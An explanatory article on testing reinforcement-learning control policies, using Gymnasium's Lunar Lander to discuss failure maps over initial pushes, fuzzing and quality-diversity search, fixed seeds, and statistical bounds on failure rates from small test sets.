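# Where trained control policies fail: mapping failures over starting conditions

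## Start conditions, failures and failure maps

A control policy is a rule that picks a machine's next action from what its controller observes at that moment. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or a program can find it through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the rule (usually a neural network) to collect more reward over a whole run. A policy trained this way can succeed from nearly every situation in which a run can begin and still fail from a few. Where those few are, and whether they are close together, matters to anyone judging the policy from a limited number of tests. Most of the vocabulary for describing this comes from software testing, where people have long asked the same questions about ordinary programs.

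### One landing

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a page in the manual of an open-source collection of simulated control tasks, describes a small spacecraft that must land on a pad. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen, above uneven ground, and the simulator gives it one push of random size and direction. At every step, the policy receives eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the rate of turn, and one number for each of the two legs showing whether it touches the ground. The policy returns one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. The run ends when the body of the craft hits the ground, or when the craft leaves the screen sideways or comes to rest.

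The start condition is the setting from which one such run begins. For the lander, it is the push $x = (f_x, f_y)$, given by its horizontal and vertical parts. The policy receives eight numbers describing the craft once it is already moving, and eight more a fiftieth of a second later, but never the push itself. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) insist on this distinction in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where a test case is an initial configuration of the simulator and the tester changes nothing after the policy's first action. Choosing the push by hand takes some extra work because most simulators have no setting for it. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) built a software wrapper that sets the start before each run and logs what follows.

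The input space is the bounded set of all start conditions under test. In *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an older version of the task, the simulator draws each part of the push uniformly between −1000 and 1000, so the natural input space is a square with sides of 2,000 units. A tester who follows a code comment's suggestion to use 1500 for a harder game gets a square 2.25 times as large, and the added area is all pushes stronger than the default range allows. A failure percentage therefore means little without the bounds of the input space.

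A failure is a run that the test oracle rejects, where the test oracle is the rule for what counts as failing. Sources define this rule differently. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reject a landing if the craft crashes or leaves the screen. Lin and colleagues accept only a safe landing on the middle pad. The manual regards a run as a solution if it earns at least 200 points. The simulator allows a craft to settle gently on a slope beside the pad. Such a landing passes the first rule and fails the second, and its result under the third depends on how much fuel the craft burned and how straight it flew. Mazouni and colleagues also stop every run after 1,000 steps. A craft still hovering then has neither crashed nor left the screen, so it passes their rule as worded.

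*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) follows standard engineering usage, in which a fault is a defect in the program and a failure is the misbehaviour it produces. A neural network has no faulty line of code to point to, and papers on policy testing often call the failing start itself a "fault".

### The test as a function

Fix the policy, and fix the seed, the number that determines every random event in the simulator. Each start x then has one outcome, which defines a function: $F(x) = 1$ if the run from x fails and $F(x) = 0$ if it passes. A failure map is a record of F across the input space, in practice at a finite number of points. The failure rate is the average of F, weighted by how probable each start is:

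$$\theta = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the starts, and for a finite list of starts the integral becomes a sum. If all starts are equally likely, θ is the share of the input space that fails, which is how Huang and colleagues define the term. Otherwise, θ depends on how likely the failing starts are. Suppose a policy fails only in one corner, covering 4 per cent of the square. Under uniform pushes, θ is 0.04. If real pushes are mostly gentle and only one in a thousand falls in that corner, θ is 0.001, even though the policy and the map are the same.

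The failure rate also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose the square is divided into 100 equal cells, ten by ten, each 200 units wide, and two policies pass or fail uniformly within each cell. Policy A fails in the four cells of the lower right corner, where the push is hard to the right and hard downwards. Policy B fails in one cell somewhere in the middle of each quarter of the square, and no two of these cells touch. Both have a failure rate of 4 per cent under uniform pushes. From any failing start of policy A, exactly two of the four moves one cell up, down, left or right lead to another failing cell, while for policy B none do. A tester who has found one failure of policy A can therefore find the rest by testing neighbouring cells, and an operator can avoid them all by ruling out a single corner. Finding one failure of policy B gives hardly any help in finding the other three.

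A failure region is a connected set of failing starts, so policy A has one and policy B has four. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) distinguishes a region's size from its geometry. Testers classify the geometry with a rough scheme that Huang and colleagues trace to earlier work by Chan and others. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes the scheme most fully. In a block pattern, the failing inputs concentrate in one or a few compact regions. In a strip pattern, they form a narrow, elongated band. In a point pattern, they stand alone or form very small regions scattered over the whole input space. The scheme is deliberately loose, and *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) counts a circle as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip.

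Strips have a familiar cause in ordinary software. A program treats inputs on either side of some border differently, the programmer puts the border slightly in the wrong place, and every input between the right border and the wrong one gets the wrong treatment. A lander policy that switches from one manoeuvre to another at slightly the wrong speed might fail along a band of pushes for a similar reason. Point failures are harder to pin down, since a compact region narrower than the distance between two tests can show up as a single failing test with passes all round it. Whether a failure looks like a point depends partly on how closely someone looked. (For tasks in which the controlled system should settle at one target, control theorists study the complementary set, the starts from which it does settle, under the name basin of attraction.)

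### What a fixed seed does

F has a single value at each start only because the seed is fixed. A computer's random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In the lander, this generator sets the heights of the terrain around the pad and adds a small scatter to the engines' thrust at every step. The code draws the scatter whether or not an engine fires, so under the same seed the fortieth step of every run gets the same disturbance, whatever the policy did earlier. With the seed fixed, only the push can vary. If the policy is also deterministic, the same push produces the same run every time, and each start on the map is either black or white. Mazouni and colleagues used this setup, which reduced their input space to the two numbers of the push. Lin and colleagues also ran every test under one fixed seed, but they let the seed vary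 when choosing which starts to test.

The method depends on the simulator being deterministic. According to the manual, version 3 of the lander fixed non-deterministic behaviour that arose because the program did not fully clear the simulated world between runs.

A binary map also describes one landscape and one sequence of engine disturbances. A push that fails under this seed and under no other looks exactly like a push that fails under all of them. To tell the two apart, one has to let the seed vary and give each start a failure probability,

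$$q(x) = P(\text{failure} \mid x),$$

the share of seeds under which the run from x fails. The failure rate becomes the average of $q(x)$, weighted by $p(x)$ as before, and the map turns from black and white into shades of grey. A region with a sharp edge under one seed may well have a blurred edge in the grey map, because the edge need not fall in the same place for every terrain.

A grey map takes many runs, because q(x) can't be estimated from a single run. The tester has to repeat each start and count the failures. If 10 of 100 landings from one push fail, the estimate of q is 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.03, and those 100 landings cover only one point of the map. Avoiding these repeats is a fair reason to fix the seed. So is the reason Mazouni and colleagues give, that random dynamics make results unstable and prevent anyone from replaying a given test.

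### Grids, random draws and guided searches

A grid places starts at equal distances along each axis. With a spacing of 100 units, the lander's square needs 21 values per axis, or 441 runs, and the map has no large gaps. Mazouni and colleagues were able to do four million runs. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe a start. With 21 values for each quantity, a grid over four quantities needs 194,481 runs.

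In random testing the tester draws starts independently, usually uniformly. The fraction that fails is an unbiased estimate of θ for the distribution they were drawn from, whatever the shape of the failing set. Each uniform draw has a 4 per cent chance of hitting a failure of policy A, and the same chance for policy B. But independent draws clump and leave gaps. Adaptive random testing, which Huang and colleagues survey, tries to spread them out. In its first version the tester draws several candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest start that has already passed, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. This helps if failing starts cluster, because the neighbours of a pass are then likely to pass as well. It helps much less if the failures are isolated points.

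A guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next start. The most common kind is fuzzing. The simpler of the two fuzzers that Mazouni and colleagues examined fills a pool with random starts and measures how much a small disturbance changes the reward of each. It then picks a start from the pool, favouring the sensitive ones, changes it slightly and runs the result. If the run fails, the fuzzer records the failure. If it passes but earns less reward than the original, the changed start joins the pool. This steers the search towards low-reward starts, which helps if they lie near failures but can mislead otherwise.

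A guided search cannot directly give the failure rate θ. If 60 of its 1,000 runs fail, the 6 per cent reflects where the search concentrated its runs, and θ may be far smaller.

### When the failure belongs to the policy

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy* (2022), count a state as a bug in a policy only if some other policy does better from it. In a pass-or-fail test, this means that the policy fails from state x but some sequence of actions from x succeeds, which they call an avoidable failure. If a downward push is so violent that the craft hits the ground before its main engine could stop it, the oracle records a failure, but they argue that this is not evidence against the policy, because no controller could have done better. The definition covers the whole run, so a start can be a bug even if the policy's first action there is the best one available and the mistake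 comes a hundred steps later.

The second condition can change the count. If no policy could succeed from one of the four cells where policy A fails, that cell does not count, and policy A fails in three of the 99 solvable cells, about 3 per cent.

It is hard to show that a start is solvable, because this generally means solving the control problem from that start, and people mostly train policies where solving it directly is impractical. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026), Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann take a start where a policy failed and run other policies saved during the same training process. If any of them succeeds, the failure is proven to be a bug, but if they all fail, the question stays open. Lin and colleagues admit a start only if some feasible sequence of actions succeeds from it. They checked that the starts they judged hardest were solvable,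 and published reference agents that others can use to check each failure. Checking each failure is stronger than checking only the hardest starts, which relies on the testers having ranked difficulty correctly.

A tester doesn't need a second controller to show that a failure was avoidable. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method in which the tester takes a situation the policy has solved and makes it easier. If the policy then fails, it has a bug. For example, suppose the lander clears a hill and lands safely, but crashes after the tester lowers the hill and keeps the push and engine disturbances the same. The engine firings from the first run would still have worked, so the crash was avoidable.

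A fixed seed makes solvability somewhat too easy to satisfy. A sequence of actions found by search may succeed only because it suits that seed's engine disturbances, which no controller could predict. Another policy acting on the same eight numbers is a fairer standard. With random dynamics, the comparison has to be between two policies' failure probabilities from the same start anyway, and both have to be estimated from repeated runs.

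## Four million landings on a lunar lander grid

Mazouni, Gotlieb, Helge Spieker and Mathieu Acher were re-testing MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained policies that Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022. They added three tasks to the original four, including the lander. The lander was the only one of the seven on which fuzzing did no better than random testing, so they mapped it to explain the result.

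### How MDPFuzz picks its next test

MDPFuzz adds one rule to the simpler fuzzer, which Mazouni and Gotlieb call Fuzzer. Both begin with a pool of random starts and measure the sensitivity of each as

$$e = |R(x+\Delta x) - R(x)|,$$

where $R(x)$ is the total reward of the run from x and $\Delta x$ is a small random shift.

Fuzzer and MDPFuzz both pick a start with probability proportional to its sensitivity e, so they pick a start with e = 40 four times as often as one with e = 10. On the lander, they then mutate the chosen start by adding a small random amount to the push. When the mutated start passes, Fuzzer keeps it only if it earned less reward than its parent. MDPFuzz also keeps it if its run was unlike earlier runs.

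Coverage is the measure of how familiar a run is. MDPFuzz treats the run as a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{M-1}$ and estimates how probable such a sequence is, given the runs so far:

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction is the estimated density of the next state given the present one. The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A low d means the policy has followed a sequence of states that is rare in the data used to fit the models, and the search keeps the start if d is below a threshold. Plain Fuzzer does not use these density estimates.

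The product of several hundred fractions is very sensitive to their average size. In a run of 300 steps, fractions averaging 1.1 multiply to more than two trillion, and fractions averaging 0.9 multiply to about 0.00000000000002. Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most coverage values were either close to zero or extremely large, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference to the number of failures found.

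When a mutated start fails, MDPFuzz adds it to the list of failures but not to the pool, so it never mutates that start further. The only failing starts it can mutate are those that were among the initial random starts.

### Seven tasks and one tie

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage than without it in twelve-hour campaigns. Mazouni and Gotlieb found several faults in the original code. In one task, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The simulator changed those states during each run, so the pool filled with the final states of finished runs. In another task, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. For three of the four tasks, the code didn't contain the version without coverage, which the original comparison depended on. After Mazouni and Gotlieb repaired the code and added the missing versions, plain Fuzzer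 found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks.

They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random testing on all seven tasks. Each method had 5,000 tests, and they repeated every campaign five times (three times for CARLA, a slow driving simulator). Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks. Coverage never helped, and plain Fuzzer found 175 per cent more failures than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance task, and 33 per cent more on CARLA. Computing coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. Both fuzzers and the random baseline are in *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, a Python package for testing other policies.

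On the lander, all three methods performed equally. The policy fails from roughly 0.5 per cent of starts, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures, give or take five. Since the comparison uses medians of five campaigns, a fuzzer 20 per cent better could appear no better than random testing, but one twice as good would have been clearly ahead. The fuzzers also used at least 1,000 of their tests on the random starts that fill the pool, which left fewer for guided tests.

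The tie could mean that the failures had no structure or that the search couldn't use the structure they had, and the 5,000 tests don't show which. Mazouni and Gotlieb guessed that the failures lay evenly over the square, in which case a search that concentrated its tests would gain nothing. But a tie can also occur when the failures are bunched together, if sensitivity and reward carry no information about where they are. The fuzzer then picks parents more or less at random from a pool that is itself random and shifts each of them a little, so its tests are still spread almost evenly over the square. About 0.5 per cent of these tests fail, however the failures are arranged.

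### The map

They checked their guess by running the policy from 4 million evenly spaced pushes, ranging from −1000 to 1000 on each axis. If both axes have the same number of values, the grid is 2,000 by 2,000, with a spacing of about one unit. This is 800 times the run budget of a single campaign. A failure rate of 0.5 per cent means about 20,000 failed landings.

The failures were not evenly spread. If the square were divided into 100 equal cells, an even spread would put about 200 failures in each, and the map clearly departs from that. Mazouni and Gotlieb point to the lower right corner as a dense region, but they don't measure it or count the separate regions, so the corner could be one compact block or a dense scatter of smaller patches. All the failing starts together cover about 20,000 square units, the area of a square with sides of about 141 units, or 7 per cent of the width of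 the input space.

So the guess was wrong, and the tie needed another explanation. Mazouni and Gotlieb would have expected the fuzzers to move towards the dense regions and do better. They interpreted the tie as a limitation of searching by mutation and left its cause for later work.

It is somewhat surprising that sensitivity helped so little, given the reward rules in *lunar_lander.py*. The simulator replaces the last reward of a run with −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen, and with +100 if it comes to rest. If one of two nearly identical pushes leads to a landing and the other to a crash, their total rewards should therefore differ by about 200 points. Suppose five of 1,000 starts in the pool lay next to the boundary between landing and crashing and had a sensitivity of 200, while the other 995 had a sensitivity of 10. The five would receive 9 per cent of the picks, or about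 365 of 4,000. If half of those tests crashed, the fuzzer would find some 180 failures, seven times as many as random testing. It found nowhere near that many, so very few starts in the pool can have had a sensitivity so far above the rest.

One likely reason is that the pool is sparse. A thousand random starts on four million square units leave roughly 60 units between neighbours. A start shows high sensitivity only if its small shift crosses an edge, and if the shifts are only a few units long, most edges pass between starts without affecting any. The pool rule doesn't help either, since it keeps new failures from becoming parents.

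Lin and colleagues argue more generally that a well-trained policy earns high rewards almost everywhere, so a search that follows the reward has very little information to guide it. They report that their own search reduces testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Their explanation fits the tie, but it can't fully explain the lander results, because another search that uses reward did much better on the same square.

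### From a push to a speed

The pushes on the map are forces, and a force of 1,000 is hard to picture. In *lunar_lander.py*, the simulator applies the push to the centre of the craft and then advances the world by one step of a fiftieth of a second, with the engines off, before the policy receives its first observation. The force acts during that step only. From the outline and density of the craft's body one can work out a mass of about 4.8, and the legs bring this to about 5. The strongest push along one axis therefore changes the velocity by

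$$\Delta v = \frac{f\,\Delta t}{m} \approx \frac{1000 \times 0.02}{5} = 4$$

units of length per second. Neighbouring points on the four-million-point grid differ by only 0.004 units per second. If nothing corrected the difference, two such craft would drift 0.02 units apart in five seconds, while the body of the craft is 1.1 units wide.

The scene is 20 units wide. The craft starts in the middle, about 9.4 units above the height at which it would rest on the pad. In free fall it would reach the ground in about 1.4 seconds, and the strongest downward push shortens this to about 1.0. A push from the corner of the map combines that downward push with an equal one to the right, so the craft sets off diagonally at 5.7 units per second. Gymnasium's conversion factors for the policy's observations turn a speed of 4 units per second into 0.8 horizontally and 0.53 vertically.

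Even so, there seems to be enough room for a better controller to land from this corner, which would make these failures avoidable in the sense that Steinmetz and colleagues use. On average, the main engine accelerates an upright craft by about 17.5 units per second squared, against a gravity of 10. If the policy fires it at once, it can stop a descent of 4 units per second within about 1.1 units of height. The policy also has to tilt the craft to cancel its sideways speed, which takes time and reduces lift. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not run a second controller from the corner, so this is an estimate from the simulator's constants.

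The tested square matches the range from which the simulator draws its pushes by default. Mazouni and Gotlieb used a modified copy of Gym 0.19.0, and the limit of 1,000 appears in the source of a somewhat later release. Gymnasium is a maintained fork of Gym, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium is a standard API for reinforcement learning*. The policy came from a public collection. If it was trained with the default settings, it met pushes from the lower right corner as often as pushes from any other area of the same size, so a lack of similar starts in training would be a poor explanation for the failures there. However, only the pushes match, because the ground changes from run to run in training but stays the same for every run on the map.

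### Two searches that did better

A few months before the replication appeared, the same four researchers had tried other searches on this square. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) wanted failures that differ from each other, because a developer learns little more from a hundred pushes that lead to the same crash than from one. They used two methods from quality diversity optimisation, a type of evolutionary search that returns a collection of solutions with different behaviours.

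For the lander, they described the behaviour of a run by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. If the craft left the screen, they used the last values before it left. Pushes can produce almost the same behaviour even when they are far apart on the map, and very different behaviour even when they are neighbours.

MAP-Elites divides the plane of behaviours into cells, here 50 by 50, and keeps at most one start in each. After 1,000 random starts, it repeatedly takes a start from an occupied cell, shifts the push slightly, runs the policy, and finds the cell for the resulting touchdown. If that cell is empty, it stores the new start there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two starts has the lower reward. Most uses of MAP-Elites keep the higher score, but testers are looking for bad runs.

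Novelty Search does not use the reward. It scores each start by the average distance between the behaviour it produces and the three nearest behaviours on record, and favours those with the highest scores. Mazouni and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds with a population of 100 starts.

Each search had 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every campaign ten times. The median results on the lander, compared with random testing, were as follows.

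| Search | Failing starts | Distinct failing behaviours | All distinct behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 189% more | 14% more |
| Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 138% more | up to 20% more |
| MDPFuzz | about the same | about the same | about the same |

A 206 per cent increase is about three times as many failures. Novelty Search's results varied a lot between campaigns. Neither method does this well on every task. On a simulated walking robot, MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more failures than random testing, and Novelty Search found 56 per cent more. On a taxi routing task, MAP-Elites found at most 12 per cent more, and Novelty Search found 23 per cent fewer.

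MDPFuzz also tied with random testing here. Mazouni and colleagues suspected at the time that they had chosen poor settings for its Gaussian mixtures. The replication makes that explanation unlikely, because plain Fuzzer, which has no mixtures, also tied with random testing.

A comparison of the algorithms suggests that MAP-Elites succeeded with the same kind of small mutations because its archive can keep failing starts and use them as parents. A low reward even helps a start keep its cell. MAP-Elites also usually picks parents evenly among occupied cells, which favours failures further. Suppose 995 of the first 1,000 starts land, nearly all of them gently and close to the pad, and share 95 cells. The other five crash at unusual speeds or places and occupy five cells. The crashes then make up 5 per cent of the possible parents, though they are only 0.5 per cent of the starts. If failures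 are bunched together, many of their shifted copies will crash too. Novelty Search has a similar bias, because an unusual touchdown scores well whether or not the run fails. This explanation is likely but untested, since nobody has isolated the effect by, for example, giving plain Fuzzer the same archive.

The additional failures that MAP-Elites found were spread out at touchdown rather than near copies of each other. It found 3.06 times as many failing starts as random testing, and these filled 2.89 times as many cells, so the number of failures per cell hardly rose.

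Mazouni and colleagues also measured the average distance from each failing run's final state to the three nearest final states of other failures. Here, however, the distances were up to 30 per cent shorter with MAP-Elites and Novelty Search than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues attribute this to the time between touchdown and the end of the run, when a craft that has touched down away from the pad can try to glide across to it. They suggest that in many of these runs the craft touched down in different places and later hit the same edge of the landscape with its body.

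That may be what happened, but the distances would have shrunk anyway, because scattering three times as many points over the same area gives each point closer neighbours. With n times as many points, the typical distance is multiplied by $n^{-1/d}$, where d is the number of dimensions in which the points vary. For n = 3.06, the distances fall by 43 per cent in two dimensions, 31 per cent in three and 13 per cent in eight. A final state consists of eight numbers, but a craft that has just crashed can't vary freely in all of them, so a drop of 30 per cent could occur even if the crashes were no more alike than those from random testing. Settling this would require comparing equally large samples of failures from each method.

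### Clusters that a search creates

Gross and colleagues demonstrated Gimitest on the same square, again using a public policy, a fixed landscape, and the same test oracle. They compared random testing with plain Fuzzer and with an evolutionary search, which begins with a random population of starts and selects those with the lowest rewards. The two guided searches found specific clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push went down and to the right, which matches the dense corner on the four-million-point map.

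The clusters are harder to interpret, because a guided search tests many starts close to its earlier ones. Suppose that, in the same square of 100 cells, the policy fails from 10 per cent of the starts in cell A, 10 per cent of those in cell B, and none anywhere else. Five thousand random tests would put about 50 starts in each cell and find about five failures in A and five in B. But suppose a guided search happens to find its first failure in A, and runs 1,000 tests there and only 20 in B. It would find about 100 failures in A and two in B. A plot of these failures would show a dense cluster in A and only two points in B, even though the policy fails at the same rate in both cells.

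Dividing the failures in each cell by the number of tests there corrects for this. In the example, 100 failures in 1,000 tests and two in 20 both give 10 per cent. This only works if the tester keeps the passing runs, which Gross and colleagues included in their plot. The fraction is still only a rough guide for a guided search, which also chooses where to test within a cell. The failures in a cluster are real, but the cluster's width depends partly on the length of the mutations, and an empty area may be one that the search hardly visited.

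The border of the square can also produce clusters. In the diversity study, Mazouni and colleagues moved any mutated push that left the square back to the nearest permitted value. If a parent had a horizontal push of 995 and the search shifted it by up to 10 units in either direction, a quarter of its offspring would end up at exactly 1,000. Tests therefore pile up along the border, and so do failures wherever a failure region reaches it.

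The two lander studies that used plain Fuzzer don't quite agree on whether its failures are distributed differently from those of other methods. Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failing starts of all three methods with t-SNE, a technique that keeps close neighbours together but distorts distances and densities, and found the methods' failures evenly mixed on the lander. Gross and colleagues plotted the pushes directly and found that the failures from fuzzing were distributed differently from those of random testing. A lander start has only two coordinates and needs no projection, so t-SNE may have hidden a difference that a direct plot would have shown. The campaigns may also have turned out differently. The logs from the later study are evidence of a real difference between the methods. The policy fired its left orientation engine more often in the guided searches than under random testing,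 where the main engine was more prominent, so the guided searches had evidently put it through a different mix of flights.

The grid and the random tests are better evidence than the clusters of where this kind of policy is most dangerous, because nobody chose their starting conditions based on earlier results.

### A slice through nine dimensions

The map describes one policy under one seed, and a policy from another training algorithm may fail in other places. The seed also fixes the landscape, which restricts the map more than the phrase "one seed" implies. In *lunar_lander.py*, the simulator draws twelve random heights for the ground, then overwrites five of them to make room for the pad, leaving seven. The two parts of the push bring the total to nine random numbers, not counting the disturbances at every step. The map varies two of these nine. A much coarser grid over all nine, with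 21 values for each, would take about 794 billion runs.

The ground probably affects the result, because it is level for only two units on either side of the centre, and the slopes beyond that depend on the seed. If many of the failures in the diversity study did end at the same edge of the landscape, another seed would move that edge, and some of the failures would move or disappear. The effect on the lower right corner is less clear. Gross and colleagues found the same dangerous direction with a newer version of the simulator. This would be good evidence that the weakness lies in the policy if their landscape was different, but if they used the same policy on the same landscape, they mostly repeated the earlier measurement.

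Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the diversity study. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, extends the method to runs with random events. It uses these runs to define a general description of behaviour, so a tester doesn't need to know in advance which features matter, such as touchdown speed. Across three environments, it reports more diverse failures without a significant drop in the number found, which is a more cautious claim than the threefold increase on the fixed lander.

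## What a small test set shows about the same lander

Mazouni and Gotlieb ran their lander four million times and found that it fails from about 0.5 per cent of starts. Most people judge a trained policy on far fewer runs. Someone who tried this one from 20 random pushes would probably see 20 safe landings and conclude that it worked.

### Runs without a failure

Let p be the failure rate, here 0.005, and let the tester draw n pushes independently and uniformly from the square. Each run passes with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

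$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ tests}) = (1-p)^n$$

The chance of seeing no failures in 20 tests is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90 per cent. It falls to 61 per cent for 100 tests and 5 per cent for about 600. Half of all testers would find their first failure by test 139. The average is higher, at 1/0.005 = 200 tests, because a few testers would need many more.

The formula doesn't depend on where the failures are, so clustering doesn't change these odds as long as the tester doesn't use one result to choose the next start.

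### What a clean result rules out

In practice the tester has the result and wants to know p. One way to reason backwards is to look for the failure rate $p_u$ at which a clean result would have had only a small probability α, usually 5 per cent:

$$(1-p_u)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this bound for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Applied to the lander, it means that 100 landings without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 2.95 per cent, about six times the real one.

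This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after two statisticians who published it in 1934. If k of the n runs fail, $p_u$ is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_u^{\,j}\,(1-p_u)^{n-j} = \alpha$$

One failure in 100 runs gives a bound of 4.7 per cent. Statisticians call this Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a bell-curve approximation. The simplest bell-curve interval has a width proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate. If no run fails, $\hat p$ is zero, so the interval has zero width and the policy appears perfect. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper-Pearson as a safe default for pass-or-fail results.

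If none of the n test runs fails, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n. It follows from taking logarithms of $(1-p_u)^n = 0.05$, which gives $n\ln(1-p_u) \approx -3$, and from the fact that $\ln(1-p_u)$ is close to $-p_u$ when $p_u$ is small.

| Runs, all clean | Chance of this result if 0.5% of starts fail | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
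|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 61% | 2.95% | 3% |
| 600 | 5% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

These are one-sided bounds. Software that reports two-sided intervals splits the 5 per cent between the two ends, so its upper bound for 100 runs without a failure is 3.6 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most 5 per cent of test campaigns will produce a bound below it. It is not the probability that this particular lander fails less than 3 per cent of the time. Calculating that probability would also require a judgement, made before the tests, about how likely different failure rates are for this lander.

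Researchers still use very small samples. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates over ten trials, each a complete attempt to generate and train a robot policy. Its 95 per cent interval for ten successes out of ten, calculated with a slightly different formula, runs from 72 to 100 per cent, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

### Planning the number of runs

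A tester can use the same equation to work out how many runs to plan for. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the investigators can be 90 per cent confident that the new rate is below 31 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the lander's failure rate is below 0.5 per cent, a tester needs 598 runs without a failure.

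A good policy can easily fail such a test. One that fails from 0.1 per cent of starts, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 598 runs. A test that allows one failure needs 947 runs.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose using such bounds to accept or reject a policy whose supplier keeps its workings secret. To show with 90 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is below 5 per cent, they need 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. They rejected one policy for a simulated car that failed in 4.6 per cent of 10,000 runs, because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit.

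To save runs, they suggest adding more only while the early results still make acceptance feasible. This is a sensible way to abandon hopeless cases early, but the bound assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand. Suppose a policy fails exactly 5 per cent of the time, and the tester accepts it after 45 clean runs or otherwise continues to 77 and allows one failure. The policy has a 9.9 per cent chance of passing at 45 runs and a further 4.6 per cent chance of passing at 77. The risk of wrongly accepting it is therefore 14.5 per cent, not the stated 10, and every further chance to pass increases that risk.

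### When the runs are not independent

GS and colleagues draw a new start and new disturbances for every run, because the bound holds only for independent runs. The lander runs can still be independent with a fixed seed if the pushes are random, but the bound then covers only one landscape. Six hundred runs without a failure would put the failure rate on that landscape below 0.5 per cent, but repeating one push 600 times would count as a single test.

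Choosing a policy by its test results makes a failure bound based on those same tests less reliable. Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy. A developer might have 20 versions that each fail from 3 per cent of starts, run 100 independent tests on each, and keep one that passes them all. Each version has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62 per cent. The developer would then report an upper bound just under 3 per cent for a policy whose true failure rate is 3 per cent.

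The usual correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of comparisons. GS and colleagues do this for the nine combinations of sensor and engine noise in their policy tests. For 20 saved versions, the developer would have to reduce the permitted error from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and would need 197 clean runs to establish a bound of 3 per cent. Running a new set of 100 tests on the chosen version alone would take fewer runs.

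### A disc and a strip

A tester who places the starts on a grid can do better than these odds, but the result depends on the shape of the region where the policy fails. On a square grid with spacing $h$, the points furthest from any test are the cell centres, which are half a diagonal, or $h/\sqrt{2}$, from the four surrounding tests. Any disc of at least that radius therefore contains a grid point. The grid is certain to find a failure if such a disc fits inside the failure region, whatever the region's overall shape.

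A 40 by 40 grid on the lander's square has a spacing of 50, with the outermost points 25 units from the border. The critical radius is 50/√2, about 35.4. A disc covering 0.1 per cent of the square has an area of 4,000 square units and a radius of $\sqrt{4000/\pi}$, about 35.7, so it is just large enough that it always contains a grid point. With 1,600 random starts instead, the probability that all of them miss the disc is $0.999^{1600}$, about 20 per cent.

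A failing region of the same area could instead be a strip 2 units wide and 2,000 long, parallel to the vertical axis. A policy might fail along such a strip if it handled one narrow range of horizontal pushes badly, whatever the vertical push. The grid's columns are 50 units apart, so a randomly placed strip contains one with probability 2/50, or 4 per cent. Random tests find the strip 80 per cent of the time, as often as they find the disc.

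Averaged over all positions, both methods put 1.6 tests in each region, because 0.1 per cent of 1,600 is 1.6, but they distribute those tests differently. The grid puts between one and four tests in the disc, wherever it is. It puts 40 tests in the strip if a column falls inside and none otherwise. A column falls inside for 4 per cent of positions, so the average is again 1.6. The grid does well on compact regions because it rarely puts several tests in the same small area, and badly on the strip because 40 of its tests use the same horizontal push.

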